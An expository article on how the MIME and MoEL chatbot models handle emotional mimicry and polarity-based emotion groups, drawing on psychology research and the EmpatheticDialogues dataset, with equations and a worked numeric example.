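# Emotional mimicry and polarity-based emotion clusters in neural chatbots: what they contribute to perceived empathy

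## Mimicry, emotional polarity and empathy: the terms and the dataset

Empathetic response generation is a task in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. A program receives a message in which someone describes a personal experience, and must write a reply that acknowledges how that person feels. Neural networks for the task date from the late 2010s. *MIME* (Majumder, Hong and colleagues, 2020) describes one that divides 32 emotions by polarity, meaning whether they are positive or negative (psychologists say valence), and gives a separate role to the group that shares the user's polarity. Human raters found its replies more empathetic than those of earlier systems, but a reply that raters find empathetic may still not suit the person who receives it. Distinguishing perceived empathy from suitability requires some terms, mostly from psychology,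 and some knowledge of the conversations used to train these programs.

### Three replies to a break-up

An example message in Majumder and colleagues' paper comes from someone who has just broken up with a girlfriend after eight years and doesn't know what to do. Suppose three friends answer. Ruth writes, "That's awful. I feel sick just reading this." Tom writes, "I'm so sorry. It will get easier, and I'm here." Maya writes, "Oh no! What happened?", which is the reply MIME produced.

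Ruth has matched the sadness in the message. Hess and Fischer (2013), in *Emotional Mimicry as Social Regulation*, define emotional mimicry as imitating another person's emotional expression. They distinguish it from emotional contagion, which they define as "catching" the other person's emotion by any process. If Ruth's stomach really did turn, she has caught an emotion as well as shown one. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, use contagion more narrowly, for cases in which people are unaware of where their emotion came from. Ruth's response doesn't fit that definition, because she names the source.

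Tom's reply expresses sympathy. Lahnala and colleagues, who draw their terms from psychology, define sympathy as sorrow and concern for someone who seems to be suffering now. The sympathiser need not share the sufferer's emotion, so Tom can be sorry for his friend without feeling bereft. They define tenderness as a response to a person's vulnerability and longer-term needs, and compassion as adding a wish to protect or to care.

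Ruth and Tom both show affective empathy (Lahnala and colleagues call it emotional empathy), a largely involuntary emotional response to another person's state. Cognitive empathy is more deliberate. It means working out what another person thinks, feels and needs, mainly by taking that person's point of view. Maya's question is only a step towards cognitive empathy, because anyone can type "what happened?" without caring about the answer.

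Lahnala and colleagues cite a theory that lists six aspects of a situation that a listener can try to see from the other person's perspective: how pleasant it is, how much effort it will demand, how far the person can control it, who is responsible, how surprising it was, and how certain the outcome is. Maya can learn almost none of this from the message about the break-up. "Broke up with" may even mean that the writer ended the relationship, in which case they might also feel relief or guilt. The dataset labels the story "lonely", which is close to sad but might call for a different answer.

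Psychologists call the correctness of such inferences empathic accuracy, and counsellors depend on it. Lahnala and colleagues reprint an example from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the therapist reflects back what the patient seems to mean. A patient who has had a heart attack admits to being frightened by pain, and the counsellor answers, "It reminds you of your heart attack." The reply puts into words something the patient had left unsaid, without displaying any emotion, and the patient then questions the habit of avoiding exercise.

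### Mimpathy

The psychologist William Ickes uses the word "mimpathy" for imitating an emotion without feeling it. Lahnala and colleagues mention the term in an appendix, just after noting, citing MIME's method, that research on how humans imitate emotional states relates to some methods of generating replies. They don't call MIME mimpathic, but the word fits, because the network detects a negative emotion in a message and mixes negative emotion into its reply, though no part of it is designed to feel anything.

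A tired nurse can imitate someone's emotion without sharing it, which is called mimpathy, and still comfort them. The concept of mimpathy guards against the mistake of inferring from a sad-sounding reply that the speaker understands why the other person is sad.

Lahnala and colleagues also object more broadly that researchers in their field tend to treat a reply as empathetic when its tone matches the polarity of the user's feeling, which they consider unnecessary for empathy in general. They cite Xie and Pu (2021), who found that empathetic listeners often respond to sadness and anger with questions, rather than with the similar emotion that the matching view would predict. On that evidence, Maya responds as a fairly typical good listener would, unlike Ruth.

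### Whether people who mimic more also empathise more

MIME is based on the assumption that empathetic responses often mimic the speaker's emotion, for which Majumder and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study. In *Neural mechanisms of empathy in humans*, Carr, Iacoboni and colleagues (2003) used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, to scan volunteers while they watched or imitated emotional faces. Certain areas of the brain are active both when a person makes a movement and when that person sees someone else make it. Carr and colleagues proposed that these areas pass information through a region called the insula to the limbic system, which deals with emotion. If so, watching a face should engage much the same areas as imitating it, but less strongly. The results matched both predictions, with higher activity during imitation in premotor areas, the superior temporal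 cortex, the insula and the amygdala.

This is thin support for a chatbot. Carr and colleagues did not compare more empathic volunteers with less empathic ones, and their volunteers imitated faces as part of the task, so the scans cannot show that empathic people imitate more of their own accord. They cite earlier work on posture and mannerisms for that claim. They also did not separate one emotion from another, so the results do not support a division by polarity. Majumder and colleagues themselves extended the idea from copying a face in a scanner to choosing words for a stranger.

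*Facial mimicry, empathy, and emotion recognition* (Holland, O'Connell and Dziobek, 2020) pooled 28 studies that measured facial mimicry by electromyography, which uses sensors on the skin to detect activity in muscles such as those used to smile and frown. The studies measured empathy with questionnaires or by asking participants how they felt after seeing an emotional face. Across the 23 studies that measured empathy, its correlation with mimicry was 0.188 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.26). People who mimic more therefore tend to empathise more, but the relationship is weak. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in empathy that differences in mimicry account for, which is about 3.5%.

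The pooled correlation of 0.188 also averages over results that varied widely. Correlations were similar for affective empathy (0.13) and cognitive empathy (0.16), which is a little surprising if mimicry works mainly by spreading feelings. The choice of questionnaire mattered more. One scale of emotional empathy gave a correlation of 0.34, while the "empathic concern" part of another gave −0.02. The correlation was weaker for moving faces (0.08) than for photographs (0.20), and weaker when participants had to judge the emotion (0.06) than when they simply looked (0.18). Listeners in real conversations see moving faces and try to judge the emotion, so 0.188 may overstate the correlation in everyday life, though Holland and colleagues warn that videos and photographs differ in other ways too, such as how long an expression stays at its peak. They found no link between mimicry and skill at recognising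 emotions in faces, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the analysis included only nine studies and had a 29% chance of detecting a small effect.

Results from individual studies are mixed. In *From face to face*, Drimalla, Landwehr and colleagues (2019) recorded 70 people and found that mimicry correlated with both kinds of empathy, but their study is already in the pool, so it adds no independent evidence. *Investigating the relationship between facial mimicry and empathy* reports a test that used video and deep learning instead of electrodes and found no strong correlation.

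Correlations also don't show what causes what. On one account, feedback from the facial muscles means that making a sad expression makes a person slightly sad, which helps them understand someone else's sadness. Researchers have tried to test this by having people hold a pen in the mouth, which blocks the expression. Seventeen laboratories failed to replicate a basic version of the effect, but a later meta-analysis of 138 studies found small effects. Hess and Fischer argue that people understand the emotion first and then mimic it.

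Hess and Fischer also reviewed 40 published studies to see what people copy. The vast majority dealt only with anger and happiness. Researchers who looked for other negative emotions mostly recorded the same frowning muscle that they used for anger. Eight studies looked for mimicry of fear, and only one found the raised eyebrows characteristic of fear. Hess and Fischer conclude that the evidence supports only mimicry of valence, meaning that people respond to a pleasant expression with a pleasant one and to an unpleasant expression with a frown, without copying the specific emotion.

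MIME's two-way split by polarity is closer to this human evidence than 32 separate acts of mimicry would be. But the finding partly reflects the equipment, since sensors on one smiling muscle and one frowning muscle can hardly detect more than two kinds of response. A frown can also mean concentration or bewilderment, as Hess and Fischer point out.

Their own theory makes mimicry depend on the relationship between the two people. In two experiments they list, participants mimicked smiles from both members of their own group and outsiders, but mimicked anger and sadness only in members of their own group. In *Mimicking emotions*, Fischer and Hess (2017) add later evidence for this. Participants who were busy with another mental task still mimicked the smiles of people the experimenters had described as likable, but not those of people described as aggressive or deceitful. Fischer and Hess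 take mimicry to serve affiliation, the wish to connect, and argue that people hold back from it when they want to keep their distance.

Fischer and Hess report two findings that bear on text chat. First, merely hearing that a person is happy or sad leads observers to make a matching expression, even when the person's face is neutral. Mimicry can therefore start from words, which makes it more plausible that it extends to written conversation. Second, in a study where participants recorded their social interactions for ten days after a laboratory test, mimicry of sadness predicted positive interactions and mimicry of disgust predicted negative ones. Sadness and disgust have the same polarity, so polarity cannot determine whether matching an emotion is beneficial.

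The target of an emotion also matters. Hess and Fischer observe that people react differently to someone who is angry at them than to someone who is angry at a third person. A chatbot that has only the label "angry" cannot distinguish a user who is furious with a landlord from one who is furious with the chatbot.

### EmpatheticDialogues

MIME was trained on EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of conversations. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) built it for *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* because chatbots at the time were trained largely on internet conversations, especially Reddit threads, and human evaluators did not find them very empathetic. Evaluators found models more empathetic after further training on the new dataset.

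Rashkin and colleagues hired 810 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose an emotion word from those offered and described, in one to three sentences, a situation in which they had felt that way. Workers then chatted in pairs, with one (the speaker) telling their story and the other (the listener) replying. In another chat, they swapped roles and discussed the other worker's story. The listener never saw the speaker's emotion word or written description and had to rely on what the speaker said in the chat. In one example, a speaker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night, and the listener replies that this is scary and asks what the speaker thinks it is.

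The collection holds 24,850 such conversations, divided into 19,533 for training, 2,770 for tuning and 2,547 for testing. The average conversation has 4.31 messages of about 15 words each, so the listener has only about two turns to understand the speaker. Workers took part in 8 conversations at the median and 61 on average, so a small number of very active people supplied much of the material. After about 10,000 conversations, Rashkin and colleagues capped the most active workers at 100 conversations each.

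Workers were steered towards the emotion words used least so far, so that rare emotions would stay in the dataset. The 32 labels therefore have similar shares of the training set, from 5.1% for surprised to 1.9% for faithful.

Each conversation is labelled with one emotion word, which describes the speaker's story. The dataset has no labels for what the listener felt or expressed, or for how empathetic the reply was. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) therefore class predicting these emotion words as an "empathy-adjacent" task, meaning that it is related to empathy but does not measure it. Other researchers have annotated what listeners were trying to do with their replies and questions, but only for subsets of the dataset.

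Anyone who trains a program on EmpatheticDialogues therefore assumes that the listeners replied well. The listeners were paid strangers, and the quality of their replies varies. The human listener answered the break-up message with a condolence and then two questions, in effect combining Tom's reply and Maya's. When a speaker was proud that a son had graduated, the listener wrote only "from where ?"

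The listeners' replies partly reflect the polarity of the speaker's emotion. Rashkin and colleagues list the words that listeners used most for each emotion label, and "good" and "great" dominate the replies to joyful, proud and content speakers, while "sorry" is prominent in replies to sad and devastated ones. But "good" also ranks high in replies to nostalgic, anxious and apprehensive speakers, perhaps because listeners wished the anxious and apprehensive ones good luck.

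Rashkin and colleagues combined the lists of several earlier datasets into 32 emotion labels, some of which overlap. In *EmplifAI*, She, Pereira and colleagues (2026) considered these labels for a Japanese collection of dialogues with people who have chronic illnesses, but rejected them. They find some pairs hard to tell apart (angry and furious, afraid and terrified, sad and devastated) and doubt that "prepared" and "faithful" belong on the list. They instead chose the 28 categories of GoEmotions, which other researchers had developed on Reddit comments and checked statistically for overlap. The version in *EmplifAI* lists surprise, confusion, curiosity and realization as "ambiguous" rather than positive or negative.

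Rashkin and colleagues anticipated the complaint about near-duplicates and noted in a footnote that researchers could merge labels such as "afraid" and "terrified". How much the overlap matters depends on how the labels are used. A program that outputs "furious" for a speaker who chose "angry" is marked wrong, though no speaker would mind. Grouping labels by polarity avoids this problem because both words are negative. Labels such as "prepared" and "surprised" are harder to group this way. A person can be prepared for an exam or for a funeral, and surprises can be good or bad. "Surprised" is also the most common label in the training set.

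### The parts of a neural dialogue model

A neural network computes with numbers, so words must first be converted to numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for one item, and training adjusts the lists until items with similar uses have similar lists. Rashkin and colleagues used lists of 300 numbers for words. MIME also has an embedding for each of the 32 emotion labels.

An emotion cluster is a set of emotions whose embeddings end up close together in the trained network, as those of sad, lonely and devastated might. Researchers find clusters by inspecting the network. An emotion group is a list that the designers write beforehand, such as MIME's 13 positive and 19 negative labels. Majumder and colleagues call both "clusters", so readers can easily mistake a design decision for a result.

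An encoder turns the conversation so far into a new set of lists in which each word's numbers depend on the words around it. "Broke" therefore has different numbers in "broke up with my girlfriend" and "I'm broke until Friday". The encoder can also produce one list that summarises the whole conversation, which a classifier can use to predict the user's emotion. The models of Rashkin and colleagues and of Majumder and colleagues are much smaller than today's large language models but use the same basic design, called the transformer.

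A decoder produces the reply one word at a time. At each step it takes the encoder's output and the words of the reply so far, and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts such scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

Here s_i is the score of option i and n is the number of options. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. An emotion classifier uses the same function. If there were only three emotions, and the break-up message scored 2 for lonely, 1 for sad and 0 for excited, softmax would give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Softmax always gives every option some probability, so a network can blend several emotions instead of using only one.

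Training needs a measure of error. For the reply it is the negative log-likelihood,

L = −[log p(y_1 | x) + log p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log p(y_m | x, y_1, …, y_{m−1})]

where x is the conversation so far and y_1 to y_m are the words that the human listener actually wrote. The error is small when the network gives those words a high probability, and training nudges all the numbers in the network, embeddings included, in the direction that reduces it. Empathy appears nowhere in the formula. With an exchange like the one about the graduation, the network reduces its error by making "from where ?" more probable, and warm congratulations would count as a miss.

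## How MoEL and MIME turn a user's emotion into a reply

Since the training error does not reward empathy, designers who want emotion to play a separate role must build it into the network. *MoEL* (Lin, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) gives each of the 32 emotion labels in EmpatheticDialogues its own decoder. *MIME* (Majumder and colleagues, 2020) encodes the conversation as MoEL does but replaces the 32 decoders with two blends of emotion embeddings, one positive and one negative.

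### MoEL: a decoder for each emotion

Lin and colleagues designed MoEL, short for "mixture of empathetic listeners", to improve on two existing kinds of program. The first used a single decoder to answer every user, while another part of the network learned to name the user's emotion. Lin and colleagues argued that a single decoder would tend towards generic replies. The second wrote in whatever emotion the operator chose, so someone had to know beforehand which emotion would suit the situation. That is often hard to say. For example, a reply to a woman whose dog has died might reasonably sound sad or caring.

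MoEL first joins all the messages so far into one string and adds an extra symbol at the front. Each word enters the encoder as the sum of three embeddings, for the word, its position and the person who wrote it. The encoder's output for the extra symbol is q, a list of 300 numbers that summarizes the conversation. MoEL also learns a list k_i for each of 32 emotions, and scores each emotion by the dot product q·k_i. Softmax turns the 32 scores into probabilities, where p_i is the estimated probability that the user feels emotion i. Lin and colleagues call this part of the network the emotion tracker.

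All 32 decoders receive the encoded conversation and the words of the reply so far, and decoder i computes an output V_i. One more decoder, which serves every emotion, computes V_0. MoEL then adds the outputs:

V = V_0 + p_1 V_1 + p_2 V_2 + … + p_32 V_32

The model adds the decoders' outputs together, always giving the shared decoder full weight and weighting the others by their probabilities. A final decoder converts the sum into probabilities for the next word.

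This formula treats all 32 emotions alike. If the tracker gave the break-up message 0.5 for lonely, 0.3 for sad and 0.2 for excited, the excited decoder would have a weight of 0.2, because no rule excludes emotions with the wrong polarity. MoEL's actual reply to that message, which Majumder and colleagues print beside MIME's, was "oh wow, that must have been very exciting!" They don't report the probabilities behind it. A high value for excited could explain the reply, but so could an error in the final decoder.

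Lin and colleagues trained the tracker and the decoders together. They added −log p_e, where e is the speaker's emotion label, to the usual error for the words of the reply. At the start of training the probabilities are close to random, so a conversation about a funeral could end up training the joyful decoder. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues often substituted the correct label for the tracker's probabilities early on. The chance of a substitution at training step t was

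ε = 0.001 + 0.999 · exp(−t / 10,000)

which starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 after 10,000 steps and to 0.05 after 30,000. By then the decoders learn mostly from the tracker's own guesses, mistakes included.

The training command that Lin and colleagues published with their code also sets an option called "topk" to 5. Their paper doesn't describe this option. Its name suggests that only the five most probable decoders contribute, but the equation in the paper sums over all 32.

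### What MoEL's decoders learn

Lin and colleagues examined what each decoder had learned by keeping a conversation fixed and putting all the weight on one decoder at a time. In one conversation, labelled hopeful, a user's husband has lost a job, but the user hopes he will soon find a full-time one. The hopeful decoder generated "what kind of job is it?", and the proud decoder generated congratulations for the husband. The sad decoder generated "i am so sorry . i am sure he will be fine", which Lin and colleagues considered more meaningful than the hopeful decoder's question.

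Each decoder is therefore named for the user's emotion. The sad decoder has learned how people answer someone who is sad, and its reply to the job loss consoles the user without sounding especially sad. MoEL has no mechanism for mimicry, so any match between its replies and the user's emotion comes from the human listeners' replies it learned from.

The job-loss message also contains two emotions under one label, which is an argument for blending. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, criminals have shot the user's neighbour, and the tracker puts weight on both annoyed and afraid. MoEL answers, "that is horrible! i am glad you are okay!" The tone suits both emotions, but the reply addresses the user's safety when it was the neighbour who was shot. Lin and colleagues think the final decoder was confused by the many other emotions that also had noticeable weights.

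Having so many decoders makes MoEL larger. It has 23.1 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 16.95 million for a similar network with one decoder. The training set also has only about 610 conversations per label, so a decoder trained only on its own label would have very few examples to learn from.

### MIME's classifier and its two groups

MIME encodes the conversation as MoEL does, with the same three kinds of embedding and an extra symbol at the front. Majumder and colleagues call the resulting summary c. Each emotion i has an embedding E_i of 300 numbers, and MIME scores the emotions by comparing these embeddings with the summary:

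s_i = E_i · (W c)

where W is a learned table of numbers that transforms c before the comparison. Softmax converts the 32 scores into probabilities, and training penalises the network by −log P(e) for the speaker's label e.

So far this is close to MoEL's tracker. But MoEL uses its lists k_i only to weight the decoders, whereas MIME uses the embeddings first to recognise the user's emotion and then to help generate the reply. The 32 embeddings have 300 numbers each, so they make up only 9,600 of MIME's 17.8 million parameters.

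Majumder and colleagues then divide the labels into two groups:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Positive (13) | confident, joyful, grateful, impressed, proud, excited, trusting, hopeful, faithful, prepared, content, surprised, caring |
| Negative (19) | afraid, angry, annoyed, anticipating, anxious, apprehensive, ashamed, devastated, disappointed, disgusted, embarrassed, furious, guilty, jealous, lonely, nostalgic, sad, sentimental, terrified |

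According to the MIME paper, intuition guided the split of emotions into positive and negative lists. Some placements are open to dispute, and training cannot correct them because the lists are fixed before it begins.

Majumder and colleagues assume that people usually answer good news with positive emotion, though sometimes with ambivalence. They expect replies to bad news to mix some negative emotion, which matches the user's, with some positive emotion to comfort them. With a single softmax over 32 labels, as in MoEL, any weight on "hopeful" leaves less for "sad". MIME computes separate softmaxes for positive and negative emotions, so the weights in each group add up to one. Every reply therefore starts from both a positive and a negative blend, whatever the user feels, and later steps determine the balance between them.

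### Drawing the two blends

MIME chooses the weights partly at random. From the summary c, it computes a list of means μ_g and a list of spreads σ_g for each group g. It then draws a list of random numbers r from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and computes

z_g = μ_g + r × σ_g

d_g = softmax(F_g(z_g))

e_g = the sum of d_g,i E_i over all labels i in group g

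The multiplication in the first line is element by element. The result, z_g, is called a latent vector because it exists only inside the network. F_g is a learned layer that turns z_g into one score for each label, so d_g contains 13 weights for the positive group and 19 for the negative. The last line uses these weights to average the embeddings in each group, which gives the two blends, e_pos and e_neg.

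Majumder and colleagues added the random draw because MoEL's replies were often generic and repetitive. To a user who had lost a favourite hoodie, MoEL wrote "i am sorry to hear that" three times in a row. The idea comes from *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2016), which describes a network that draws a latent vector for a whole message before writing the words. Serban and colleagues argued that a network that varies only in its choice of each next word learns mostly local patterns. A draw made once per message can influence broader features, such as topic or sentiment.

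MIME also makes its random draws before the first word. It then writes the reply with beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial replies at each step and involves no chance. So if MIME gives two different replies to the same conversation, the difference comes from the draws.

In one of Majumder and colleagues' examples, a user is jealous of a friend, a 32-year-old surgeon who earns 200,000 a year. The full model replied "i would be so jealous!", and the version without this randomness replied "that is a good idea." The first reply is clearly better, because the second makes no sense in context. But the human listener advised the user not to be jealous, because surgery is a very stressful job, and that advice may help the user more than sharing the jealousy.

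### The mimicry rule

The two blends now receive new names, according to the polarity of the user's emotion:

if the user's emotion is positive: m = e_pos and m̃ = e_neg

if the user's emotion is negative: m = e_neg and m̃ = e_pos

Majumder and colleagues call m the mimicking representation and m̃ the non-mimicking one. Emotional mimicry in MIME consists of a rule that either swaps two inputs or leaves them in place.

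MIME's rule matches only the polarity of the user's emotion. For a lonely user, the negative blend could consist mostly of guilty and furious, with hardly any lonely, and still count as mimicking. Hess and Fischer found good evidence for facial mimicry that is roughly this coarse. Unlike a person who frowns at bad news, though, MIME also prepares a blend of the opposite polarity.

MIME next attaches m to the encoding of every word in the conversation and runs the result through a second encoder. It then repeats this with m̃, using the same encoder and parameters, so the two passes differ only in the blend attached to the words. Each pass returns 300 numbers per word, written M_i for word i in the mimicking pass and M̃_i in the non-mimicking pass.

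### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses a simplified MIME with three labels in each group and embeddings of two numbers instead of 300. All the example's numbers are invented. The first user is the lonely person who sent the break-up message.

For the negative group, let the scores for lonely, sad and angry have means of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4 and a spread of 0.5 each, and let F_g leave them unchanged. If the random numbers are 0.6, −0.2 and −0.8, the scores become

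1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.8

1.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1

0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0

and softmax gives weights of about 0.6 for lonely, 0.3 for sad and 0.1 for angry. A second draw of −0.8, 0.8 and 0 would give about 0.32, 0.52 and 0.16, so sad would lead instead of lonely, although the message is the same.

The table gives the embeddings, the weights from the first draw, and the weights for a second user, who is proud that their son has graduated.

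| Label | Group | Embedding | Weight for the lonely user | Weight for the proud user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caring | positive | (2, 3) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| hopeful | positive | (3, 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| proud | positive | (5, −2) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| lonely | negative | (−4, 2) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| sad | negative | (−3, 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| angry | negative | (−2, −5) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For the lonely user, the blends are

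e_pos = 0.5 × (2, 3) + 0.4 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (5, −2) = (2.7, 1.7)

e_neg = 0.6 × (−4, 2) + 0.3 × (−3, 1) + 0.1 × (−2, −5) = (−3.5, 1.0)

Lonely is a negative label, so m = (−3.5, 1.0) and m̃ = (2.7, 1.7). If the encoding of "girlfriend" is (1, 0), the second encoder receives (1, 0, −3.5, 1.0) for that word in the mimicking pass and (1, 0, 2.7, 1.7) in the non-mimicking pass.

For the proud user, the same calculation gives e_pos = (4.3, −0.9) and e_neg = (−2.9, −0.6). The blends differ from the earlier ones because the conversation is different, and they would differ even without the mimicry rule. The rule only swaps their roles, so m is now the positive blend and m̃ is the negative one. The negative weights still add up to one, so the network computes a full-strength negative blend even though this parent is not complaining.

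### The gate

MIME has to combine the two passes. For each word it puts the two results side by side, which gives a list of 600 numbers, and computes a gate value between 0 and 1 for each of them:

M′_i = [M_i, M̃_i]

G_i = sigmoid(A M′_i + a)

fused_i = B (G_i × M′_i) + b

The model learns A, B, a and b, and the multiplication by G_i is element by element. Sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The last line also reduces the 600 numbers back to 300.

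To continue the invented example, suppose the mimicking and non-mimicking passes return (−2, 1) and (1, 2) for "girlfriend", and the four gate values are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying each of the four numbers by its gate value gives (−1.8, 0.3, 0.2, 1.6). If the last layer adds the two halves, the fused result is (−1.6, 1.9). The mimicking pass has the larger effect on the first number, and the non-mimicking pass has the larger effect on the second.

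Neither this toy model nor the real one has a single value that measures how strongly it mimics, although Majumder and colleagues write of mimicking "to a varying degree". The toy model's mimicking pass has two gate values, 0.9 and 0.3. The real model has 600 for each word, or 12,000 for a message of 20 words. Averaging them wouldn't help much, because the next layer can enlarge some of the numbers, shrink others or reverse their sign. The gate values for the two passes also don't have to add up to one, so a high value for one pass doesn't imply a low value for the other.

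The gate also determines whether the swap has any effect. Because both passes use the same encoder, swapping m and m̃ merely exchanges M_i and M̃_i, which then arrive at the gate in the opposite order. In the toy model, the order would change from (−2, 1, 1, 2) to (1, 2, −2, 1). With all four gate values at 0.5, the fused result would be (−0.5, 1.5) either way, and the mimicry rule would make no difference at all. With gate values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 as before, it changes from (−1.6, 1.9) to (0.5, 1.4). (The real gate would also compute new values for the new order.)

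The swap therefore always puts the blend with the user's polarity in the first of two slots. Training can teach the later layers to treat that slot in a particular way, but the equations don't require them to favour it. The layers could in principle learn to rely mainly on the second slot, and the model would then lean towards the opposite polarity even though the first slot is labelled "mimicking" in the equations.

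The slots also fit a little awkwardly with Majumder and colleagues' assumptions that happy users should get mostly positive emotion and sad users a mixture. On those assumptions, the first slot should carry more weight for happy users than for sad ones. The same layers serve both, so the gate has to produce this difference from the contents of the slots. It may well do so, since those contents include the encoded words of the conversation.

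### From the fused encoding to words

A decoder then generates the reply word by word from the fused encoding. MoEL runs its emotion-specific decoders again for each word, whereas MIME sets its emotional mixture before the reply begins.

Majumder and colleagues train all of this together by minimising one sum:

L = L_cls + L_pos + L_neg + L_resp

L_cls is the penalty for misjudging the speaker's emotion. L_resp is the negative log-likelihood of the human listener's reply. L_pos and L_neg control the random draws for the two groups. Each kind of penalty can have its own weight, but Majumder and colleagues set all the weights to 1.

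### Where the polarity comes from at run time

The equations for MIME's mimicry rule use the speaker's emotion label, which the dataset supplies during training. A message typed into the finished program has no label, so MIME predicts the emotion with its own classifier and looks it up in the two lists.

The first choice of MIME's classifier is correct for 34% of test conversations, and the correct label is among its top five for 77%. MoEL's figures are 38% and 74%. Majumder and colleagues suggest that MIME's first choices suffer because the same embeddings also have to help write the reply. Still, 34% is well above the roughly 3% expected from random guessing. Many errors are also harmless for the mimicry rule because the polarity is still correct, as when the classifier labels a lonely user "sad". Majumder and colleagues don't report how often the classifier gets the polarity right, which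 is the figure that matters most for the rule.

When MIME gets the polarity wrong, it swaps the two blends, m and m̃. Moving one percentage point of probability from lonely to hopeful can cause a swap by changing the polarity decision from negative to positive. In MoEL, the same move changes the weights of two decoders by 0.01.

Suppose the classifier gives hopeful 0.30, lonely 0.25, sad 0.25 and devastated 0.20. Hopeful is the most probable label, but the negative labels total 0.70. The paper doesn't specify whether MIME uses the top label, which would make the emotion positive here, or the group totals, which would make it negative.

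MIME may also be less robust than MoEL to such mistakes. Lin and colleagues gradually withdrew the correct labels during training, so MoEL's decoders were trained with a tracker that was sometimes wrong. Majumder and colleagues describe no such step. If the rule followed the correct label throughout training, the later layers were never trained on conversations in which the blends were in the wrong slots.

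One printed example may be a mistake of this kind. A user describes being drunk at a bar and ignoring an attractive girl's advances out of loyalty to a girlfriend. The conversation is labelled "faithful", which is in the positive group, and the human listener wrote that the user should be proud. MIME replied, "wow, that must have been so embarrassing." The classifier might have chosen a negative label such as "ashamed", but the gate could also have weighted the negative blend more heavily after a correct classification. Majumder and colleagues don't report which emotion the classifier predicted.

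The opposite happened with an apprehensive user, whose frightening story ended well. Apprehensive is in the negative group, yet MIME replied positively and called the events a beautiful memory. Majumder and colleagues reasonably praise this reply. They attribute it to the close connection between context and emotion in their model. Mimicry of the labelled emotion is an unlikely explanation, since the reply has the opposite polarity.

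### Whether the blends reflect what human listeners expressed

Majumder and colleagues describe d_pos and d_neg as distributions over the emotions of the response. Something in training would have to connect these weights with the emotions that human listeners expressed before we could conclude, from a weight of 0.5 for caring in d_pos, that the model has learned that a good listener would express care at this point.

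The network of Serban and colleagues has a direct connection to the human reply. During training it computes two distributions for the latent vector z. One of them, P, depends only on the conversation so far (C). The other, Q, also depends on the reply y that a person actually wrote. Their training objective amounts to minimising

KL[Q(z | y, C) ‖ P(z | C)] − E[log P(y | z, C)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. E is the average over draws of z from Q. The first term trains P, which uses only the conversation, to match Q, which uses the human reply. The second term rewards latent vectors that help to reproduce that reply. At run time there is no human reply, so the network draws z from P.

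Majumder and colleagues say that they follow this method, but their version has a different quantity where the human reply was:

L_g = KL[Q(z_g | e_g, C) ‖ P(z_g | C)] − E[log P(e_g | z_g, C)]

The blend e_g has replaced y in both places. The paper defines e_g only as the weighted average of embeddings that the model computes from its own latent vector, so it does not record anything a person did. The second term therefore rewards the model for recovering its own blend, and the first pushes P toward Q, which is conditioned on both the blend and the conversation. The model can bring the first term to zero by making Q independent of e_g, regardless of what the human listener wrote.

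Serban and colleagues also found that a network learns to use its latent vector only if training is adjusted to encourage this. They hid 25% of the words from the decoder during training and slowly raised the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1 over the first 60,000 or 75,000 batches. They report that these measures helped substantially. Majumder and colleagues describe neither measure.

The human reply influences MIME's weights through L_resp. If listeners often write "sorry" to lonely speakers, training will make "sorry" more probable by adjusting the embeddings and the layers that produce d_pos and d_neg, among other parameters. The weights might therefore come to resemble the emotions in human replies. But the network could just as well reduce its error with weights that make no psychological sense, because the later layers can learn to turn any consistent blend into the right words.

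L_cls ties the embeddings to the speakers' emotions. It trains the embedding of caring to match conversations in which the speaker felt caring, such as one about making soup for a sick boyfriend. When MIME puts caring into a reply, it therefore uses an embedding learned partly from people describing their own care for someone else.

The training data, EmpatheticDialogues, labels only the speaker's emotion. Majumder and colleagues reuse the files that Lin and colleagues prepared for MoEL, which Lin and colleagues describe as three parallel lists of contexts, replies and emotion labels. So neither the equations nor these files directly tie MIME's sampled weights to what the human listener expressed.

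Later researchers tried to supply the missing label. *Empathetic Response Generation with State Management* (2022) trained a classifier on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labeled by emotion, and used it to label every message in EmpatheticDialogues. The system could then learn to predict the listener's emotion separately from the speaker's. The classifier was right 70% of the time on its own test set, so many of the new labels are probably wrong. *Emp-RFT* (2022) labels listeners' replies with a classifier trained on speakers' written descriptions of their situations. That classifier may be less reliable on a reply such as "Oh no! What happened?" because it learned from people describing their own experiences.

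*Affective Decoding for Empathetic Response Generation* (2021) addresses a related weakness by learning separate emotion embeddings for speakers and listeners. The words closest to the label "proud" include "happy" and "honour" in the speaker's set, and "congratulations" and "celebrate" in the listener's set. People evidently use different words to express pride than to respond to it, and a single embedding for "proud", as in MIME, has to cover both.

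Even a perfect emotion label might miss much of what listeners do. *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020) found that many speakers' messages in EmpatheticDialogues carry one of the 32 emotions, but that most listeners' messages carry an intent, meaning something the listener is trying to do. MIME's reply to the break-up, "What happened?", fits this pattern because it has an obvious purpose but would be hard to assign to either of MIME's two groups.

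## What MIME's evaluation shows about grouping and mimicry

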